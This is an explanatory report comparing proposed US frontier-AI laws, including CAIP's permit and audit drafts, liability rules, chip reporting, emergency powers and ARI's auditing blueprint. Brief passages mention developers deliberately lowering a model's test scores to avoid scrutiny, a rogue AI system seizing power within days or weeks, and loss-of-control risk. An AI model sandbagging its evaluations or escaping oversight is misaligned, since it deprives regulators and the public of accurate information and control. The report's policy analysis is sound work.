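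The rules for extremely high-concern systems were the closest the bill came to a ban. The bill would have required the agency, when writing these rules, to consider whether developers had mathematical proofs that a system was aligned, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate itself. Mowshowitz doubted that any system powerful enough for this tier could pass. In practice, then, CAIP was proposing to prohibit such systems until safety science improved, without specifying which systems would be covered.

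### Two developers under the 2024 draft

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

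6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 63 per cent of the threshold, so the system is of low concern and the developer has no duties. Another developer uses the same data for a model with 70 billion parameters. The total is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the threshold, and the system is at least medium-concern. (With this much data, a model crosses the line at about 11 billion parameters.)

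The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model therefore registers its plan and begins training. In the third month, the model reaches 80 per cent on a listed benchmark, and the developer stops training. It applies for a hardware permit for its computers and a training permit to continue. If it applies for both at once and the panels take their full 60 days, it cannot resume training for two months. After training, it applies for permits to keep the weights and to deploy the model, which takes up to another two months. If it later wants to offer the model to a substantially different group of customers, it has to apply again.

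These figures are close to those of real models. Nine days after CAIP's announcement, Meta released Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The larger model would have exceeded CAIP's threshold. In July 2024 Meta released a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 times the threshold. The companies with the most capable models now generally do not publish their training compute. But if the largest runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate Larsen cited in 2023, a run matching Meta's in mid-2024 would have grown to nearly 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, about a thousand times the threshold.

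Other lawmakers chose higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). A version of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, but it also covers models that learn from the outputs of a model above that threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, also uses 10^26, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

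Mowshowitz already thought in 2024 that the 10^24 threshold was too low, though crossing it would have triggered only registration and monthly tests, which were far less burdensome than a permit. The 80 per cent rule might have caused more trouble. Bleys had predicted in 2023 that Llama models would soon pass 80 per cent on MMLU, and if the list had included a similar benchmark, ordinary progress would have brought more and more models into the permit system. The proposal required the agency to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year, but only to check whether they were adequate. Mowshowitz wanted it to check also whether they were still necessary, so that it would raise any that had become too strict.

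### Constitutional limits and agency discretion

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that blocks speech before it is published, and American courts rarely allow one. Mowshowitz replied that critics like Duffield object in these terms to every bill, so their warnings carry little information. That may be a fair complaint about Duffield's record, but it doesn't address whether the bill is constitutional.

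*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of possible limits on AI models and research, takes the problem more seriously than Mowshowitz did but reaches a milder conclusion than Duffield. It identifies three main grounds for challenging such laws, which are the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment, and administrative law, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers plan for these challenges. The four permits also seem unequally exposed to First Amendment challenges. A rule against publishing model weights is much easier to describe as censorship than a rule about who may own a cluster of chips, which has little to do with speech. This is particularly true when the publisher is a researcher who wants others to study the weights.

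Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, objected that Congress and the courts could do too little to restrain the new agency. He called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career and pointed to its section on rulemaking. New federal rules normally face a waiting period during which Congress can review them. Under CAIP's bill, the Administrator could skip this period by declaring that a delay would worsen a major security risk. Mowshowitz found this reasonable, since Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards.

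Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about another clause. When Congress cancels a rule, the agency normally may not issue one that is "substantially the same". CAIP's bill treated a rule as new if at least one important threshold or consequence differed by 20 per cent. If Congress had cancelled a rule with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could have reissued it at 1.2 × 10^24. He called this "shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed.

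The bill also restricted the courts. A judge could not weaken a rule that made a definition stricter unless the agency had exceeded its authority or there was "clear and convincing evidence" that weakening the rule would pose no major security risks. To meet the second condition, a challenger would have had to prove that a future system was safe, which nobody knew how to do. Another clause told judges who found part of the law unconstitutional to rewrite that part to reduce risk as far as the Constitution permitted. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, read this as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz liked the idea of letting courts repair a law according to its purpose, but admitted that the American legal system does not normally allow this.

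The scoring rules raised a separate worry about favouritism. Because an applicant's reputation counted, following the published rules did not guarantee a permit. Mowshowitz feared that an administration could use this to refuse a permit to Elon Musk or to shut out newcomers. He saw no easy solution, because companies can game fixed rules, so rules that ignore character have to be much stricter for everyone. But if officials may judge character, they can also reward their friends. Robins was more worried that officials would be too timid, since much of the bill depended on their embracing its purpose.

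In 2023, the LessWrong user Raemon thought some powerful tool against runaway AI was necessary, but saw a problem with giving a regulator broad powers. Raemon believed the regulator would need a leader who really understood the technology, and suspected that such people would hate the job.

Officials have still exercised discretion without a licensing law, and they have explained less to the public. In August 2026 the Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models" but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The agency CAIP proposed would at least have had to issue public rules, report to Congress every year and defend its refusals in court.

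The details that CAIP left to the agency have also proved hard to settle. In 2026, two years after CAIP's draft, OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies, proposed a framework that still left much of this work to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed the framework and found that it specified preemption, the overriding of state laws, far more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would assess models.

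### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, would score poorly on the deployment rubric. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model, keep it out of particular countries or shut it down. Users can also remove its safeguards by training it further. Mowshowitz calculated that such a model would score zero on five of the rubric's eight considerations.

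CAIP tried to avoid banning open models outright. The bill barred the agency from making automatic decisions about them and required it to weigh the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development" against the danger that nobody could withdraw a model later found to be unsafe. Mowshowitz thought this evaded the issue. He argued that if a model is dangerous enough to count as high-concern, publishing its weights defeats every protection in the bill and should be illegal.

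Supporters of open models would object to the premise. They see it as an advantage that no company or agency can control what people do with the software, and many of them do not believe that the catastrophic risks are serious. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had wanted to publish its weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, a panel that followed the rubric would almost certainly have refused, while one that gave more weight to the benefits of openness could have approved. The developer would have had little basis in the bill for predicting which kind of panel it would get.

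### A new agency or an existing one

Mowshowitz also showed the bill to an acquaintance who worked on political causes unrelated to AI. This person considered it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one would already have managers, offices and enforcement staff, and could start sooner. Mowshowitz was undecided. He thought a new agency might move faster, attract better people and develop a culture suited to the problem.

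Later proposals differ on who should oversee advanced AI. A bill in Congress would put approval of advanced AI systems under the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has experience with national security research. In *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Biometric Update expected civil-liberties advocates and industry to question why an energy department should approve AI products. CAIP kept a separate office in its 2025 draft but made it smaller.

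### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that only some companies would be "positioned to accommodate a licensing regime". She argued that the cost of applying would keep others out and make the leading firms even more dominant. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said instead that rules for frontier models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and give start-ups and independent researchers an advantage, because their less dangerous systems would be exempt. Suresh Venkatasubramanian disagreed with Levine, arguing that any limit on who may work on risky AI would favour today's leaders.

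Levine's argument works for companies that never want to build a frontier model. Under the 2024 draft, the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model would have had no paperwork. The argument does not help a company that hopes to catch up with OpenAI, which would have to cross the threshold at some point and would then need lawyers, security staff and enough money to keep expensive machines idle while it waited for a decision. CAIP's scoring rules added to the disadvantage because they counted resources and reputation, which established firms have more of. The bill included exemptions from application fees and support for small businesses, but the fee would probably have been one of the smaller costs.

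Raji was criticising licensing in general, months before CAIP published its bill. The size of the effect depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have extended regulation to companies well behind the leaders, but CAIP's second draft set a much higher one.

### Private audits in the 2025 draft

CAIP published the 2025 draft at the end of April, when Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Green-Lowe described the draft as "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on "bureaucracy and administrative law". Hawley had supported licensing, but a large new agency with its own judges was hard to propose to a party that wanted to cut the federal government.

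A developer would first hire independent auditors to check whether its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. According to a press release by the Center for AI Policy (2025), a new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The administration would have special powers to recruit technical experts, since it would have to judge whether audits were accurate and complete. Data centres would have to meet minimum standards for security and for checking their customers. The bill also kept provisions on liability, chip reporting and emergency powers.

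Green-Lowe argued that audits should be compulsory because outside evaluators had too little bargaining power. Some companies already invited evaluators to test models, but no law required it, so the companies could limit what the evaluators saw. Evaluators often had to rush and received an early version that lacked some of the final model's abilities. If an inadequate audit could prevent a release, a company would have a reason to give evaluators more time and better access.

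He did not expect voluntary standards to achieve the same thing, because a single company that refused to follow them could release a dangerous system. He cited OpenAI's broken promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research. ARI similarly wrote in 2026 that each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years.

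The audit scheme resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in April 2023, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traced the FRONTIER Act's private auditors to this proposal and argued that such a market would attract engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. Clark opposed licensing two months after making the proposal, so a scheme based on auditors could appeal to people who disliked permits from a government panel. The danger is that developers would look for lenient auditors, which CAIP sought to address by giving the federal office the power to reject auditors' work.

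Because of that power, the 2025 draft was still a licensing bill. Companies would have needed federal permission to deploy a covered system, and Duffield's objection about prior restraint applied to it as much as to the 2024 draft.

The larger change was that the 2025 draft exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would have been far below this limit. If each of its chips performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $9 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Even a $100 million run, which Larsen had described in 2023 as typical of large systems, would have been far below the limit.

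The 2025 dollar threshold greatly weakens the entrenchment objection, since a company that can spend $1 billion on training can afford an audit. But it conflicts with CAIP's own argument for effective compute. As algorithms and chips improve, developers can build equally capable systems for less money, so a fixed dollar limit exempts more of them over time. The 2025 threshold might therefore have missed dangerous models, whereas the 2024 threshold was likely to cover too many as the years passed.

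Green-Lowe also answered the objection that testing requirements would help China overtake the United States. He argued that the security standards for data centres would slow the leakage of American technology to China more than the audits would slow American companies. He also thought that a country would gain nothing by winning a race to build a system that nobody could control. In his view, haste would pay off only if recklessly built AI adopted its makers' values anyway and China was so close behind that "three extra weeks" of testing decided the outcome. He considered this combination very unlikely. His conclusion depends on the estimate of three weeks, but the 2024 draft gave a panel 60 days for one permit.

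### Why CAIP did not ask for a ban or a pause

Green-Lowe thought that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect humanity better than audits if governments could agree on one and enforce it. He did not ask for one because he saw no way for CAIP to bring it about. Requests for a moratorium made no progress with congressional staff, while talk of mandatory audits led to meetings with more senior staff and invitations to edit bills. He preferred "some progress toward a marginally helpful policy" to almost no progress toward the best policy.

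CAIP described the same bill more dramatically on its website, where *Model Legislation* (2025) called it "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The two descriptions are compatible if the bill was necessary but far from sufficient. Green-Lowe did acknowledge that it could not permanently prevent anyone from deploying superintelligence, but he expected it to catch many of the flaws that could cause accidental disasters in the next few years.

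He also argued to people who wanted a pause that the bill would immediately start the work needed for one. The government had no list of the country's data centres and did not know who owned advanced chips or which models counted as advanced. Before it could stop frontier development, it would have to hire experts and collect this information, which he thought would take at least several months. The 2025 draft would have given the government much of what it needed to build the "stop button" that CAIP's founders had wanted in 2023, but left the decision to use it for later.

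CAIP offered to help congressional offices write a compromise version of the bill or split off a single part, and was willing to leave its name off the result. For offices that found even this too ambitious, it had a separate plan with three "bite-sized" policies.

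## The liability, chip-reporting and emergency provisions

CAIP's permits and audits would have applied before a company released a model. Both drafts also covered what would happen if a dangerous model was released anyway, including who would pay for the damage and what powers the government would have to stop it. The 2024 draft added prison terms. Both drafts would also have had the government track AI chips, partly so it would know where to send an order to stop.

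### Liability in the two drafts

Tort law lets people sue over harm that others cause them. Usually the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove negligence. American courts reserve it for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that are dangerous even when done carefully.

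According to Mowshowitz, the 2024 draft gave AI developers a duty of care and also made them strictly liable, with an exception for "bona fide error". Liability was joint and several, so victims could collect the whole sum from any one responsible party. Both victims and the government could sue, and courts could add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model was open source, or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment.

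Mowshowitz supported civil liability in principle but thought CAIP had set it "maximally high, at least within the range of sanity". He suspected that this went too far and that a compromise would be wise, though he claimed no legal expertise. He also expected a model bill to start high.

The exception for bona fide error could have weakened the package considerably. The phrase appears in older consumer statutes such as the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, under which a debt collector escapes liability if it proves that a violation was unintentional and happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. If CAIP's exception worked the same way, a careful developer could still have avoided paying, and "strict" liability would mainly have shifted the burden of proof to the developer. That would still have helped victims a good deal, because most of the evidence about how a company trained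 and tested a model is in the company's own files.

The 2025 draft kept joint and several liability but narrowed the right to sue. Green-Lowe described a "limited private right of action" for groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages from an AI disaster. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf when a model created major security risks. In its press release for the draft, the Center for AI Policy promised a "standard of care" and clear liability rules, and did not mention strict liability or punitive damages.

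Claims of that size would probably reach court as class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that class actions will be important under any AI law that allows private enforcement, because tools that automate decisions on a large scale can also do harm on that scale. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) opposes private rights to sue over AI, which it says critics call "vigilante actions". It argues that these rights let for-profit lawyers sue anyone they accuse of breaking the law, when state officials can already prosecute fraudulent or deceptive uses of AI. This objection is weaker against CAIP's 2025 draft than against most state bills, because the draft's billion-dollar minimum would exclude nearly all the routine lawsuits that worry the institute, and an AI system can cause a disaster without deceiving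 anyone.

### A $2 billion disaster

Suppose an AI system causes $2 billion in damage. A court finds the model's developer 30 per cent responsible and a small firm, whose plug-in connected the model to the equipment that failed, 70 per cent responsible. The small firm has only $50 million in assets.

If each company pays only its own share, the developer pays $600 million. The plug-in firm owes $1.4 billion but can pay only $50 million, so the victims collect $650 million, about a third of their losses.

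Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs can seek the full $2 billion from the developer. The developer can then try to recover the plug-in firm's share, but the firm has only $50 million. The developer ends up paying $1.95 billion, or 97.5 per cent of the damage, although it was 30 per cent responsible.

That looks unfair to the developer, but Green-Lowe argued that developers could otherwise escape accountability by handing responsibility to "under-capitalized business partners". A developer facing a $1.95 billion liability has a strong reason to check what other firms are building on its model and whether they carry insurance. It also has a reason to turn small firms away, which would hurt start-ups that had done nothing wrong.

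An $800 million disaster would fall below the 2025 threshold for private suits, so its victims could not use the new right to sue even if the developer were clearly responsible. They would have to rely on the federal government to sue, or on any claims they had under ordinary state law.

If "tangible" covers medical bills, lost earnings and damaged property but not grief, an accident that kills many people may not reach $1 billion. At an assumed $2 million in such losses per death, an accident would have to kill 500 people to reach that amount.

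### What liability adds to permits

Green-Lowe wanted liability as well as permits because regulators would never know everything a company knew about its own system. A company that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to act on what it knows, even after it has its permit. The economist Steven Shavell made a general version of this argument in his 1984 paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He argued that liability works well where companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and that regulation works better where companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI has all of these features, so his reasoning favours using both.

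A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI on SB 1047, the California safety bill, reached a similar conclusion. It called the bill's rules reasonable but also argued for strict liability, at least for harm that comes from building systems with unpredictable capabilities, because companies do too much of an activity when others bear part of the cost.

Strict liability can deter releases that negligence law does not. Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society should expect a net loss from the release. If the company has taken every precaution that a court would call reasonable, it owes nothing under negligence law and releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $1 billion and does not release it.

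This works only if the company can pay. If it has $20 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected bill falls to $200 million and it releases the model after all. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the disasters that CAIP cared about most.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way round it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued for strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the company's assets are too small to cover $800 million of the expected damage. Suppose the same release also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor accident of the same type, with $10 million in damage. Punitive damages of $8 billion for that accident would add $800 million to the company's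 expected costs, equal to the damage its assets can't cover.

Courts would resist this. They normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 800 times the compensation and depends on an estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil's insurance proposal is easier to imagine. The 2024 draft would have let the new agency require insurance, a provision Mowshowitz welcomed. But no insurer could cover $100 billion in losses without heavy support from others.

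The need to prove causation also limits liability. If terrorists use a chatbot while making a biological weapon, their victims have to show that the chatbot's help made a difference, even under strict liability. If the terrorists ran an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no record of its answers.

Lawsuits need courts, claimants and a solvent defendant. If humanity permanently loses control of AI systems, nobody will be left to collect damages, and companies that understand this will not fear paying them. Green-Lowe also worried about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand over decisions until they no longer run their own affairs. That process might never produce an event to sue over. Liability can help with these dangers only indirectly, by making companies more careful about the smaller accidents that might come first.

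Even where strict liability works, it might lead companies to hold back models that would do more good than harm. A company would pay for all the harm its model did but would not receive all the benefits, many of which go to customers and the public. Some in Congress wanted to limit developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, which would give certain developers immunity from civil liability.

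### The Future of Life Institute's state bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published model bills for state legislatures that relied on liability and required no permits. The main bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), or ARCH Act, would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes blasting. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

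The ARCH Act covers developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, a threshold that each state could change. They would be strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months, and the deaths can come from several models as long as one developer controls them all. Many separate fatal errors in medical advice might therefore count as a catastrophe.

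| | CAIP's 2024 draft | CAIP's 2025 draft | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Duty of care and strict liability, with an exception for bona fide error | A standard of care | Strict liability, with no exception for careful developers |
| Who shares joint and several liability | AI developers | Model developers, plug-in developers and end users | Frontier AI developers |
| Who can sue | Victims and the government | Groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage, and the federal government | Any victim of a catastrophic harm, alone or in a class action, and the state's attorney general |
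| Control before release | Government permits | Private audits and a federal permit | None |

In the $2 billion example, if all the damage was to property, the ARCH Act would let victims sue the developer for the full amount. The plug-in firm would owe nothing under the Act, even though it was 70 per cent responsible. A contract requiring the firm to reimburse the developer would be void. The victims could still sue the firm for negligence under ordinary law, but it has only $50 million.

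The institute justified this in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) by arguing that developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. This is a good reason to protect a firm that merely passes on the model's outputs, but not one whose own carelessness caused most of the damage.

The ARCH Act would treat the $800 million disaster differently from CAIP's 2025 draft. Property damage alone would not be enough for victims to sue under the Act, but each victim could sue if the accident had shut down a power grid or killed 100 people.

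The bill is less clear about open-weight models. One clause makes developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of releasing the weights. Another makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm that their frontier models cause, with no time limit and no mention of foreseeability. A court would have to decide whether the narrower clause protects developers of open-weight models or repeats part of the broader one.

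A single state could apply liability to almost the whole industry this way, because the Act applies whenever people in that state can use the model. Rhode Island legislators had already proposed a much lower bar in *H 5224* (2025), which would, under certain conditions, make developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, even without a catastrophe. Rhode Island's *H 8052* (2026) again proposed liability regardless of how careful the developer was.

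### Chip sales and data centres

Liability depends on finding out who caused a disaster, but to stop one, the government would need to know who has the hardware. The 2024 draft would have tracked "high performance" AI hardware, and Mowshowitz asked what "high performance" meant. CAIP's model legislation let the head of the new agency update the definition of a high-performance chip as technology changed.

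The 2025 draft was more specific and would have required any wholesaler that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter to report to the government. Green-Lowe wanted these reports, together with the customer checks at the largest data centres, to show officials who was accumulating chips, what they planned to do with them, and whether the market was changing suddenly.

At the speed assumed earlier, 100 chips would take about five years to train the 70-billion-parameter model. But the threshold applied to the seller's total sales, so a buyer could not avoid it by splitting an order into small batches. Meta used roughly 16,000 chips for its largest model of 2024. To collect 16,000 chips in one quarter without any reports, a buyer would need at least 162 wholesalers that each sold fewer than 100.

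The rule would still have missed some hardware, because reports on new sales do not show where older chips are, and American officials would have had trouble inspecting data centres abroad. After reading the 2024 draft, Jules Robins also pointed to a recent Google paper suggesting that developers might be able to train a frontier model on scattered machines, without gathering specialised chips in one place. Mowshowitz agreed that this could eventually make monitoring impossible, but he expected the method to remain inefficient for some time at the scale of truly dangerous models and thought the government should go ahead anyway.

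CAIP's strongest argument for the records came from Green-Lowe, who expected that without them, officials would need months to work out which companies to stop if the government ordered a pause. By then it might be too late. This is a good reason to collect the information early, even if nobody ever orders a pause. Opponents of a pause could see the records as a step towards one, and they would be partly right, since CAIP openly wanted the government to be able to order one.

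### Emergency powers

Under the 2024 draft, the President could declare an emergency for up to a year in response to a national security risk from AI. A longer emergency would need Congress's approval. During the emergency, the President could suspend permits, impose safety measures, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI work nationwide. The bill also allowed any other action, consistent with the rest of the law, that the agency's Administrator considered necessary against an imminent major risk.

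A year-long general moratorium could ruin a start-up whose investors had paid for a single large training run, and the government could impose one without a vote in Congress. An administration could also exaggerate a threat to punish a company it disliked. Mowshowitz took the danger seriously and said he hated states of emergency. But he thought a President had to be able to shut down an AI project that threatened the country, and that Presidents already had this power in practice. He preferred to have it written into law, with elections as the check on abuse.

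Green-Lowe made a related argument for the emergency powers in the 2025 draft. Without clear rules, officials might hesitate while they worked out what they were allowed to do, or panic and nationalise the whole industry over a minor threat. A reader of Mowshowitz's post imagined the government firing missiles into Google's data centres and arguing afterwards about whether that was legal.

Green-Lowe accepted that emergency powers would not help in every case. If people lost control gradually, Congress would have time to pass an ordinary law. If an AI system improved itself extremely fast, the government could not react in time. The powers were for the cases in between, where a rogue system or a reckless developer needed days or weeks to seize power. According to its press release, the 2025 draft also protected businesses by compensating innocent parties who suffered losses in an emergency.

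His claim that the government had "no legal authority to intervene" in an AI emergency was too strong. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) identified several laws that the government might use to track and license AI, including the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but they thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

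Existing laws are poorly suited to an AI emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for instance, covers threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping an American company's runaway model in Virginia. Green-Lowe could more easily have defended the claim that the government's authority was uncertain and incomplete.

### Prison terms and whistleblowers

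The 2024 draft set prison terms of 10 to 25 years for the most serious offences. They applied to people who:

- ignored an emergency order when they could have complied;
- trained a system after the agency had refused a permit;
- knowingly broke the conditions of a permit;
- knowingly lied in an application, or falsely promised to take safety precautions.

Lesser offences carried six months to a year in prison, plus fines. They included using or improving a frontier model without a permit, recklessly causing a safety requirement to fail, knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately lowering a model's test scores to avoid scrutiny.

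Mowshowitz noticed that the two lists gave developers a bad incentive. A developer that went ahead without applying for a permit would commit a misdemeanour, but one that went ahead after being refused would commit a felony, so a developer that expected a refusal would do better not to apply. He also thought sabotaging a test should be a felony, since it amounted to lying to the regulator, or perhaps worse. Robins also found some penalties light for violations that could prove decisive.

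Mowshowitz doubted that the threat of a decade in prison would scare engineers away from lawful work, because the felonies required knowledge or open defiance, which the government would have to prove. He admitted that ten years could be too much for an engineer who ignored a permit condition, and hoped that prosecutors would go after the people in charge.

Proving what someone knew usually takes documents or witnesses from inside the company, which is one reason to protect employees who report violations. The 2024 draft included such protections in a section that Mowshowitz approved with "yes, yes, obviously". CAIP thought they could also be adopted separately from the draft. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), it asked Congress for whistleblower protections, emergency preparedness and cybersecurity standards, and acknowledged that major legislation would be hard to pass in an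 election year.

CAIP's announcement of the 2024 draft listed criminal liability and whistleblower protection among its main provisions. The announcement of the 2025 draft mentioned neither, which suggests at least that CAIP no longer wanted to emphasize prison terms when it approached Republican offices.

### The severability clause

Most large statutes have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. The ARCH Act has an ordinary one. CAIP began the clause in its 2024 draft by warning that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm". Courts were to keep the rest of the law only where this would not be counterproductive for reducing major security risks. The instruction to rewrite unconstitutional parts, which Matt Mittelsteadt had attacked as a way round the Constitution, applied where removing a part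 would make the law ineffective.

If a court decided that the permit for holding model weights violated the First Amendment, an ordinary severability clause would remove that permit and keep the other three. CAIP's clause would first require the judge to consider whether the other three did more good than harm on their own. The judge might then have to write a narrower rule on weights, perhaps one covering only models with a proven ability to help build weapons.

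Mowshowitz pointed out that the condition on keeping the rest of the law made the clause weaker than usual, because it could lead a court to strike down more of the law. He defended the instruction to rewrite by citing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld that law's penalty for people without insurance because it could be read as a tax. Mowshowitz argued that if the Court had ruled otherwise, a clause like CAIP's could have let the judges turn the penalty into a tax and spared Congress from having to pass the law again.

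Mittelsteadt's attack was unfair, because the clause kept judges within the Constitution. But the instruction for judges to rewrite provisions would probably have failed. Federal courts can read an ambiguous law narrowly or refuse to enforce part of it, but they generally leave writing new provisions to the legislature. A safer draft would have included a narrower fallback for each permit requirement that a court might strike down, so that Congress had already approved the replacement.

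## The narrower programmes of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the CAIS Action Fund

While CAIP promoted one comprehensive bill, ARI and the CAIS Action Fund mostly asked Congress for separate measures, such as funding for a standards agency or tighter controls on chip exports. Both groups also worked in the states, where the Action Fund backed a bill with binding duties for frontier developers. In August 2026, more than a year after CAIP ran short of money, ARI published its own plan for binding federal standards.

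### Rules borrowed from other industries

ARI's founders wanted to refute a claim they often heard from Silicon Valley, that Washington doesn't know how to regulate AI. Carson told Axios that the government regulates drugs, aircraft, banks and nuclear plants differently, but that its "regulatory toolkit" is adaptable. ARI's first proposals therefore came with precedents:

- an AI Auditing Oversight Board, after the body that oversees the auditors of public companies;
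- "know your customer" checks from banking, to limit who could train AI on American cloud computers;
- databases of AI incidents, like those in cybersecurity;
- an AI Suppliers Group of democracies, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint for federal law, sets out the auditing idea in much more detail. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Companies pay the accountants who check their books, which gives the accountants a reason to be lenient. Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect audits and punish auditors for bad ones.

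ARI's blueprint would apply to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The developer would publish a safety framework covering five risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. For each risk, it would explain how it tests its models and which test results it would have to act on. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and could not later lower the margin of safety.

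If a developer promised to withhold any model that can break into a power grid's control systems without human help, examiners would ask whether the developer kept the promise and whether the promise was good enough. At first, the government would answer both questions itself. Officials would test the model, and a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect the company's practices. ARI wants both because a test can show that a company did nothing when its model crossed a danger threshold, and an inspection can show that nobody ran the test.

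Private auditors would join later, and only where the regulator certified that enough competent ones existed. In the second phase, the developer would choose an accredited auditor to examine the hacking risk alongside the government. In the third, the developer would choose one auditor for each risk and the government would assign another, for up to ten audits per developer across the five risks. If one auditor cleared the company and the other found a violation, the regulator would review the difference and could withdraw accreditation from an auditor that had acted in bad faith. In every phase, only the government would decide whether a framework was adequate.

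ARI changed how auditors are paid, which was the weakest point of the accounting model. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pass them on to the auditors. Auditors would have to rotate, and no developer could supply more than a set share of an auditor's revenue.

The blueprint also includes reporting rules based on those for public companies, which file reports every quarter and after important events. A developer would report each quarter how far it had automated its own research, and would have four business days to report a sudden change. If AI agents made 10,000 changes to its research code in a quarter and engineers examined 500 of them, it would report a review rate of 5 per cent. The filings would be confidential, apart from summaries on safety and oversight.

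The analogy with finance is limited. Accountants have detailed rules for calculating a company's profit, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe. A company sells a subsidiary on a particular day, whereas automation may increase gradually, without any single change that clearly requires a report. Close supervision can also fail, as it did when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The Fed's own review found that its supervisors had seen serious problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

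Like CAIP's 2025 draft, ARI's plan combines private audits with federal power, but it would not routinely require a permit to deploy a model. It also limits emergency powers more tightly. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, whereas a presidential emergency under CAIP's 2024 draft could last a year.

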